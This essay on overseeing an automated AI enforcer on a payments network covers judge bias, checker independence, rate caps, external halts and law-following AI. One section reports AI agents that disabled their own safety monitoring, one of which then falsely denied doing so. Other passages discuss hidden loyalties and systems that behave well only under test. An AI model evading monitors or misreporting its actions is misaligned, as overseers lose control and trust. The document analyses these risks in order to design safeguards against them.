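Researchers call a model that grades other models' work a judge. Besides making the same mistakes as the models it grades, a judge may be too generous to work that resembles its own. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' answers to hard questions without seeing the correct answers. A Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right, and 67% of a larger Llama model's. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% against the Qwen model's 41%. Across all nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher marks, even after allowing for accuracy.

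This could be the same problem in another form, since a judge that would give the same wrong answer will mark it as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves for this reason, and underrated stronger ones. A checker that is weaker than the enforcer would therefore report some of the enforcer's correct decisions as mistakes.

Clear rules don't remove a model's bias toward its own output. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) is the closest test to rule enforcement. It used yes-or-no criteria that a program can verify, such as whether a text contains commas. Some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass an output that failed a criterion if the output was their own. On a set of coding tests, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to do so, but that ratio compares two small numbers, because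 GPT-5 was right on 97% of those verdicts overall. A majority vote among five judges reduced the bias without eliminating it.

Hiding which model wrote an answer doesn't help much either. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers without the models' names. On average, each model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did. Showing the names made the bias slightly smaller. Doctors haven't finished reviewing the answers, so the study doesn't show which rankings were right.

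Familiar wording is one likely reason AI judges favour output from their own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from four families. No model judged its own output, yet each family still favoured its own, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Text from a judge's own family was also about twice as predictable to it, word for word, and controlling for this reduced the bias by 61%. However, *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks, checked its judges for the same bias and found no strong pattern.

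The checker should judge the raw transactions without seeing the enforcer's written reasons, as human reviewers should. This would stop it from favouring a decision to suspend because the reasons are written in a familiar style, but it wouldn't help when both models misread the same transaction.

### Choosing the checker

The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to use a checking model from a different developer. In *SynthAVE*, doing so lowered the correlation from 0.53 to 0.34, enough to catch about 90 more breaches a day on the payments network. In Kohli's panel, models from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, against 0.39 for other pairs, but each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between top models from different providers (0.42) as between models in Google's Gemini family (0.40).

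Models sold under different brands can also have a common origin. Kim and colleagues found two models, one from Google and one from Writer, that gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection. As Reed and colleagues note, major cloud providers supply pre-built AI that other firms put into their own products, so two vendors may be selling the same model. The network's contracts should require each vendor to name its underlying model. It is still worth using a checker from a different developer, if only because a vendor shouldn't grade its own system.

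A less capable model can be a more independent checker than a second top model. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the most capable models and smaller ones that anyone can download. The smaller models were wrong about a third of the time, so suppose a checker missed 34% of breaches and had that low correlation with the enforcer. If two models have miss rates *p* and *q* and correlation *r*, the share of breaches that both miss is *pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)). Here that comes to about 242 breaches a day, fewer than the 291 that two top models would miss together. However, a checker that was wrong about a third of honest transactions would flag over three million of them a day, so this works only if the overseer can tune it to flag rarely.

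Accuracy can matter more than independence in other tasks. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, a majority vote of the three top models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a more varied group of eleven. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared reviewers of AI-generated work and found that small models from another family did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. Top models did somewhat better, but the difference could have been due to chance. About 9% of the second model's false alarms came from gaps or biases in its own training, mostly because it reported real features or tools as non-existent. On the payments network, an older checker might flag every payment to a service that launched after the checker's training ended.

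Of the available checkers, simple fixed rules differ most from an AI enforcer. A rule can flag a second payment of the same invoice or a transfer above the owner's cap, and anyone can rerun it, as they could the arithmetic that enforced the governance graph. If a set of rules caught only 47.5% of breaches, independently of the enforcer, it would leave no more undetected than an AI checker as accurate as the enforcer at *r* = 0.5. Offenders can learn the rules and stay within them, so the overseer would have to keep adding new ones.

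Rules can also govern what happens to a model's output. *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) describes a design in which a learned system returns a safety score with a measure of its uncertainty, and explicit rules then allow the action, block it or hold it for verification. The rules also hold a case if auditors have seen too few like it, however certain the score is. This second check would be useful on the payments network, where two similar models might both misjudge a new kind of honest business. The paper's two demonstrations show that the design runs, but not that it catches more mistakes.

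### Where to send human reviewers

When two systems judge the same cases, a natural plan is to have people review the ones on which the systems disagree. In *ReviewMap* (2026), models classified comments from scientific peer reviews, and the 69 items with disagreement contained 30 of the 47 errors. Kohli's figures imply that disagreement would have exposed about 90% of the panel's wrong verdicts, but someone would have had to read 681 of the 1,000 items. The workload was also heavy in *CARF* (2026), where a model screening scientific articles disagreed with human experts on 2,104 of them, or 40%. In a separate test, the model's disagreements included 11 of 14 known errors.

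The remaining errors are those on which everyone agreed, 17 of them in *ReviewMap*. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites*, a 2026 audit of German health insurers' websites, sensibly concludes that disagreement can be used to select cases for human review, but agreement isn't enough to close one.

On the payments network, sending every disagreement to a person would save very little. At *r* = 0.5, the two systems would disagree on about 50,000 transactions a day. At five minutes per transaction, reviewing them would take about 520 people. A more independent checker would disagree more often, on about 100,000 transactions a day at *r* = 0.

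*Knowing When to Escalate* (2026), a study of content moderation, argues that how checkers disagree should decide which cases people read. On the network, it is enough to know which of the two systems raised the flag. When the enforcer suspends an agent and the checker would not, the suspension is wrong 99% of the time, so the operator can lift those suspensions automatically. When only the checker flags a transaction, the transaction is honest 99% of the time. A person reading such cases at random would need about nine hours to find one breach, so people should read only the riskiest ones.

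Both systems agree on about 34,000 suspensions a day, and 73% of those are wrong. Comparing the two systems can't reveal these errors, so people have to review a random sample of the agreed suspensions.

A weekly plan could look like this, assuming each case takes half an hour. A difficult fraud case could easily take longer.

| Enforcer | Checker | Cases a day | Breaches among them | Cases people read a week | Hours |
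|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspends | Suspends | 34,362 | 9,262 | 400 at random | 200 |
| Suspends | Clears | 25,088 | 238 | 300 at random | 150 |
| Clears | Suspends | 25,088 | 238 | 300 riskiest | 150 |
| Clears | Clears | 9,915,462 | 262 | None | 0 |

People don't read any transactions in the last group because they would have to read almost 38,000 to find one breach. Testing the group with planted breaches takes far less work.

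Reviewers make mistakes too. Two trained annotators in Awuni and colleagues' study agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons. If a second person independently rereads 200 of the 1,000 cases, the review takes 600 hours a week in total, or 15 full-time people. Reviewing the 400 random cases would measure the share of wrong suspensions to within about four percentage points. Reviewers can expect to find about three real offenders among the 300 lifted suspensions. If they find twenty, the operator should stop lifting suspensions automatically.

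Much smaller samples can be falsely reassuring. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a paper on AI code review, reports that a second review of 40 decisions confirmed all of them. It notes that this only rules out an error rate above about 7%, and that another model did the second review, so the result was "not verification but a second model's agreement".

A checker that can lift suspensions is part of the enforcer, so the overseer should test the two systems together. The overseer's own staff should draw the samples and read the cases. The operator shouldn't be able to replace the checker without a new measurement of *r*, because a change to either model can alter which mistakes they share.

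### Markets with only a few checkers

Using a second AI system to check an automated enforcer is like the EU's rule requiring two credit ratings for structured securities. In both cases, the second check adds little if it relies on the same poor data as the first, as when two rating agencies use the same thin data about a new kind of mortgage.

People also suffer when the systems judging them are alike. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer instead used a randomly chosen AI model to rank the applicants, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably poor candidates whom any careful employer would reject, so not all of the gap is error. But if one payments network wrongly suspends an honest florist's agent, every rival network's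 system could make the same mistake.

AI models can make the same errors for different reasons than rating agencies did. The agencies' errors came partly from a shared commercial motive, which reforms like those in Gujarat can weaken. Two AI models can share a blind spot even when nobody gains from it, and changing the fees will not remove that blind spot.

However, shared errors are much easier to measure in AI systems. Two audit firms rarely audit the same accounts, so nobody can calculate how often they would miss the same fault. An overseer can run two AI systems on the same 10,000 cases overnight. If the systems fail on the same cases too often, the overseer can try a different model or add fixed rules within weeks. A large company that no longer trusts one of the four biggest audit firms has only three others of that size to choose from.

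## Keeping the power to stop the enforcer and undo its acts

On an ordinary day, the payments network's system wrongly suspends 49,950 agents. A faulty software update could add nearly five times as many wrongful suspensions overnight, before inspectors, appeal reviewers or a second AI system found the fault. The network therefore needs limits that work while the cause is still unknown, and someone outside the operator must be able to stop the system.

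### What each restraint costs

Requiring a person's approval is practical only for the heaviest penalties. Suppose 1,000 of the day's suspensions would each cost an owner more than 1,000. Spending half an hour on each case would take 500 hours, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. Owners facing smaller penalties would depend on the other restraints.

Delaying suspensions takes fewer staff. If each suspension takes effect an hour after the notice, about 2,477 are waiting at any moment, and the operator can cancel them all as soon as someone spots a fault. The hour also gives honest owners time to object, but real offenders may use it to empty an account, so the operator would have to block large transfers in the meantime.

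Some penalties are easier to undo than a suspension. If the operator only held the suspicious payment in a separate account, a mistake would delay that payment but not stop the rest of the business. Offenders would also lose less, which weakens deterrence, so this penalty suits first offences and doubtful cases. To reverse many penalties at once, the operator needs a record of each agent's earlier status and a ready-to-run copy of the previous software version.

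The system's permission to suspend agents could also expire every 90 days unless the overseer measures a fresh error rate and renews it. This would shift the burden of proof from the people who want to stop a harmful system to the people who want to keep it. But overseers may renew out of habit, or a dispute may accidentally end enforcement and leave 10,000 breaches a day unpunished. A few fixed rules, such as the block on duplicate invoices, should therefore stay in force after the permission expires.

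A halt ordered from outside stops good suspensions along with bad ones, so it should leave detection and logging running to let the operator pursue real breaches afterwards. On the payments network, if each breach costs its victim 100, honest people lose about 1 million to breaches and 5.3 million to wrong suspensions on a normal day. If all suspensions stopped, honest people would be worse off only once breaches had risen more than sixfold, to about 63,000 a day. Offenders might manage that within days of noticing the halt, so the operator would have to repair the system quickly.

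### A cap on suspensions per hour

Suppose the operator installs an update at midnight that makes the system flag 10% of honest transactions instead of 0.5%, and nobody notices until 6 a.m. If traffic is even, the network carries 416,250 honest transactions an hour, so the update causes 41,625 wrong suspensions an hour. The system normally suspends about 2,477 agents an hour, rightly or wrongly, so a cap of 3,000 suspensions an hour leaves some room for busy periods.

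| Midnight to 6 a.m. | All suspensions | Wrong suspensions |
|---|---|---|
| Normal night | 14,863 | 12,488 |
| Faulty update, no cap | 252,125 | 249,750 |
| Faulty update, cap of 3,000 an hour | 18,000 | 17,830 |
| Faulty update, full stop when the cap is first reached | 3,000 | 2,972 |

The cap saves honest owners about 24.6 million, at 106 each, but it also lets about 2,200 offenders whom the system would have suspended keep trading for up to six hours. The cap is worthwhile unless each of them does more than about 11,000 of harm in that time.

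The last row shows a better way to use the same number, which is to make it a trigger for stopping the system. The faulty system reaches 3,000 suspensions in a little over four minutes. If reaching that number stops all further suspensions and wakes someone up, there are fewer wrong suspensions that night than on a normal night.

A cap can't detect a small fault. If the update raised the false alarm rate only from 0.5% to 0.6%, it would cause almost 10,000 extra wrong suspensions a day without pushing suspensions to 3,000 an hour. A fault that wrongly suspended 5,000 florists' agents over a day would add only about 208 suspensions an hour, so the network also needs smaller caps for each type of business. Offenders could also try to trigger the stop with 3,000 throwaway agents and commit their real frauds during the pause. Tight spending limits on new agents would make this less profitable.

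The operator could also try each update on 1% of transactions first. The faulty version would then have caused about 2,500 wrong suspensions by six o'clock. Good updates would be released more slowly, but there would be almost no other drawback.

### Whether a person in the loop is enough

Many operators would rather promise that a person approves every penalty. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, calls this the most persistent myth in AI governance, because the person often sees only the end of a chain of decisions that somebody else made. On the payments network, a reviewer could confirm that a transaction scored above the threshold without learning that an engineer had set the threshold incorrectly.

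Experiments also give reason to doubt that human oversight prevents discrimination by an AI. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some were advised by a system that discriminated, and others by one programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

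*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. But where people alone were more accurate than the AI, the combination tended to do better than either. That gives some hope for the payments network, where a careful reader of the transactions should easily do better than a system that is wrong in 84% of its suspensions. None of the experiments involved penalties, though, and people reviewing those might take more care because a decision could close someone's business, or less care after a thousand cases.

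Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) draw on this research in *Keeping an Eye on AI* and add that overseers can introduce their own errors and biases. They worry most about badly designed oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it, so that reviewers mainly serve to take the blame.

An overseer can test whether reviewers are reading the cases by comparing their approval rate with the error rate in a random sample of the enforcer's decisions. On the payments network, careful reviewers would refuse about 84% of suspensions. If the actual reviewers approve 90%, they refuse 5,945 a day, and at least 44,005 wrong suspensions go through each day even if every refusal is right.

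Human review of individual cases is only one of three layers that Gaube and colleagues recommend. In the second, developers watch results in bulk and retrain or redesign the system when it drifts. In the third, compliance staff enforce the law and contracts. Developers in the second layer can spot a faulty update much more easily than case reviewers can, because 42,000 suspensions an hour is obviously wrong even if each case looks plausible.

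By then, though, the harm has begun. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe this as a structural problem with AI agents. An agent saves no work if a person must approve every action, but reviewing only the overall pattern comes too late. They propose that whoever deploys the agent should set its rules, values and limits before it acts, including the conditions under which it must stop and hand over to a person. Afterwards that person inspects what happened and revises the limits. The hourly cap is one such stopping condition.

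This approach can fail if the operator leaves something out of the rules, the instructions to the model don't express those rules properly, the system doesn't comply, or nobody inspects the results. Baum and colleagues argue that whoever sets the limits is responsible for the outcome, even without being at fault, because that person had the chance to take precautions. Their argument is philosophical and no trial supports it, but their view of responsibility would suit the payments network. It would prevent the operator from blaming a reviewer who had ten seconds per case.

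### What EU and US rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or similar control. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to trust a machine too much. When a system identifies someone remotely by face or other bodily features, two people must generally confirm the match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border work.

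These duties don't apply yet. Last year's proposal to postpone them is now law, and the Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Systems that public authorities already use may have longer to comply, since the original Act gave them until August 2030. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding whether to grant, reduce or reclaim public benefits, so it would cover a system like Robodebt, though probably not the payments network's fraud detection.

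Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find the Act's oversight duties ill-suited to systems designed to work largely without people. Most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act, but most of the duties apply only to high-risk systems, and many agents won't be classed as high-risk.

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave federal agencies until April 2026 to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. These practices include testing before use, continued monitoring, suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm. Where appropriate, people affected should also get a timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply,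 but its chief AI officer can waive a requirement, for example if meeting it would unacceptably impede critical operations. The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems.

Both sets of rules leave the power to stop the system with the organisation that runs it. An agency with revenue targets and a backlog of cases is the least likely to use that power.

### Agents that switched off their monitoring

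A stop button is also useless if the system can disconnect it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its AI agents weakened safety monitoring while doing routine programming work. One agent silenced automatic alerts to the security team because it had earlier been told, for a different task, not to send messages. While moving a program, the other removed a monitor to make the code match an example, then falsely told the user it hadn't. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and took ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them.

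OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). The company thought the behaviour might be a "benign" kind of excessive persistence, but it had no "satisfying explanation" and had not ruled out a tendency to evade monitoring. It is making monitoring harder to disable and developing tests for that tendency.

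These programming agents penalised nobody, but an automated enforcer needs maintenance, and AI agents increasingly write and install the updates. An agent tidying the payments network's code could remove the hourly cap because it makes a test fail. Owners whose agents lost access as a result would care very little whether the maintenance agent meant to escape control, though the developer would care a great deal.

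The logs, the rules and the control that halts the enforcer should therefore be kept where neither the enforcer nor the agents that maintain it can change them. Nannini and colleagues similarly conclude from the AI Act's security requirements that limits on an agent's privileges should be enforced outside the model. If the limit is 3,000 suspensions, for example, a separate program can block the 3,001st even when the model fails to follow an instruction to stop.

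On the payments network, this could work through permits. Each hour, the overseer's server issues a permit for up to 3,000 suspensions. A separate team runs the software that opens and closes accounts, which rejects any suspension without a valid permit. The server issues the next permit only if the log's latest fingerprint has arrived and nobody has ordered a halt. If an agent switches off the logging, the fingerprints stop arriving, and within an hour the enforcer can no longer suspend anyone. The overseer can stop the enforcer sooner, without its cooperation, by canceling the current permit.

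Requiring a permit creates a new way for enforcement to fail. If the overseer's server breaks down, suspensions stop, so the overseer needs a second server elsewhere. Changes to the account software should also need approval from both the operator and the overseer. Otherwise a programmer, or an AI agent with a programmer's password, could delete the check for a permit.

The overseer should test the halt without warning. A ten-minute drill would delay about 66 correct suspensions and 347 wrong ones, a minor disruption in exchange for learning whether the halt works. The overseer should check the result from outside, by trying to suspend one of its own test agents, rather than ask the system whether it has stopped, because OpenAI's second case included a false denial.

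### An enforcer that never refuses

An enforcer that obeys every command is dangerous too, if the wrong person gives the commands. Suppose a minister tells the payments network's operator to suspend the agents of every newspaper that criticised the government. If 20 employees had to carry out the order by hand, and each had a 10% chance of refusing or telling a reporter, the chance of at least one doing so would be 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). If two engineers could do it by changing a setting, the chance would fall to 19%. If an obedient AI agent replaced the engineers, the minister might need only the operator's cooperation.

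Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, apply this reasoning to whole states. Someone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed the help of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. Advanced AI could do their work instead, and Davidson and colleagues see three ways this could help a small group:

- Leaders could deploy AI systems that are loyal only to them, in place of people who also feel bound by the law.
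- Someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that appear to serve everyone, and activate them later.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking.

They recommend rules against AI helping with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and wider sharing of powerful systems among bodies that can check one another. Their argument is about AI that is much more capable and widely deployed than a program that suspends payment accounts. But cutting off opponents' money would help anyone trying to seize power, and a network that handles everyone's payments could do it in minutes.

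Human refusal is easy to overrate. The officials who ran Robodebt kept averaging incomes for years after lawyers had warned that it might be illegal. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) accepts that existing legal limits on officials work imperfectly, but argues that even weak limits have real effects on people such as prisoners.

One of their examples is a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to withhold medicine from a disrespectful prisoner, who loses some eyesight as a result. The prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state would probably pay the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the relevant law covers only a "person", the medical staff were deceived, and the state may be immune. Fear of being sued or prosecuted restrains a human official but would not restrain the software.

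### Law-following AI and its critics

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law should place duties directly on AI agents and require developers to design agents that refuse illegal orders. An agent would be loyal to the person it works for, but only within the law. They contrast this with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when its employer would lose more from being caught than it would gain from the crime. This is the deterrence condition from the simulated market, *pS* > *G*, applied to the enforcer. When the employer controls the courts and the police, the chance of being caught, *p*, is close to zero, so the henchman will break any law its employer would gain from breaking.

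Older plans for law-abiding machines required programmers to translate each rule into code. O'Keefe and colleagues note that AI systems can now read statutes and court rulings directly, and could consult a lawyer in hard cases. They would bar AI agents from certain government jobs unless the agents can be shown to follow the law, much as a criminal record can bar a person. They also consider keeping AI agents out of government altogether, but doubt that citizens should give up the better services these agents might provide.

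Someone still has to decide what the law means. If the enforcer accepts the interpretation of the minister's lawyers, the minister can have almost any order declared legal. If it relies on its own interpretation, a private company's model can overrule an elected government, and every copy will make the same legal mistake at once. Courts have the best claim to decide, but the newspapers might go bankrupt before a judge heard the case. For the payments network, a reasonable compromise is for the enforcer to delay any order that is both unusual and severe until a court or the outside tribunal has ruled, then obey the ruling. Some lawful orders would be delayed by a few days.

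Law-following AI also offers no protection against a bad law. A government with a loyal majority could pass an act that permits the suspensions, and the enforcer would carry them out. Some human officials would still refuse on grounds of conscience. Designing an AI system to do the same would require deciding whose conscience it should follow.

It is also uncertain whether developers can build such agents. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines whether the proposal is legally sound and whether it is technically feasible, which are separate requirements. A legislature could settle how an AI agent can have duties without being a legal person, but that wouldn't make a model comply with them. A system that recognises tests might follow the law only during them, so the overseer should plant illegal orders among ordinary ones, just as it plants breaches. The idea is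 still at an early stage. More than forty scholars debated it at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) is not meant to present a consensus.

### Two bodies to start, either one to stop

An enforcer can be dangerous because no one can stop it or because it does whatever it is told. Both dangers are reasons to require two bodies to agree before it starts work or gains new powers, and to let either one stop it. The minister who wants to suspend newspapers' agents would then have to persuade both bodies.

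Suppose each body, judging independently, has a 10% chance of approving a harmful extension of the enforcer's powers, a 20% chance of failing to stop harmful enforcement, and a 5% chance of halting useful enforcement.

| Arrangement | Harmful extension goes ahead | Harmful enforcement continues | Useful enforcement stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body decides everything | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| Both must agree to start, either can stop | 1% | 4% | 10% |
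| Either can start, both must agree to stop | 19% | 36% | 0.25% |

The second arrangement greatly reduces both kinds of harm but doubles the number of mistaken halts. That trade-off is good for the payments network, where a day without suspensions does fairly little damage. It might be bad for a system that blocks attacks on a power grid, where an hour's halt could be disastrous. If one official controls both bodies, though, the first row is more accurate.

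For the payments network, the two bodies could be the public regulator, which decides what the rules should achieve, and the overseer, which measures what the system does. They aren't fully independent of each other, since the regulator nominates the overseer's head, but the regulator can't dismiss that person at will. The operator could also stop its own system at any time. In a US government system, having the power to order a halt might be enough to make the overseer lose its protection from removal, so Congress might prefer to give that power to a court.

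Lowering the detection threshold, adding a penalty, raising the hourly cap and covering a new kind of conduct should all be listed as extensions of the enforcer's powers. Without such a list, the operator could widen enforcement through a series of small technical changes that the second body never gets to vote on.

The halt needs limits as well, because someone could sell it. About 417 breaches take place in an average hour, and a corrupt member of the overseer's staff could stop suspensions for just long enough to let a friend move stolen money. A government could use the halt to protect its supporters from penalties that everyone else faces. Three rules would make both harder:

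- A halt must apply to the whole network or to a whole type of case, never to named owners.
- Whoever orders it must publish a reason within a few hours.
- It ends after 72 hours unless the outside tribunal extends it, and the same body can't order another for the same reason.

When a halt ends, the system may resume only with the powers it had before. If the operator has changed the model in the meantime, both bodies must approve the new version first.

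Requiring two approvals also slows the response to a real emergency. If a gang commits 50,000 frauds in one night, the network can't wait for two committees to meet before it raises the cap. The regulator and the overseer should therefore agree in advance on an emergency setting, for example a cap of 6,000 an hour for up to twelve hours. Either of them could switch it on alone once a month, and the other could switch it off.
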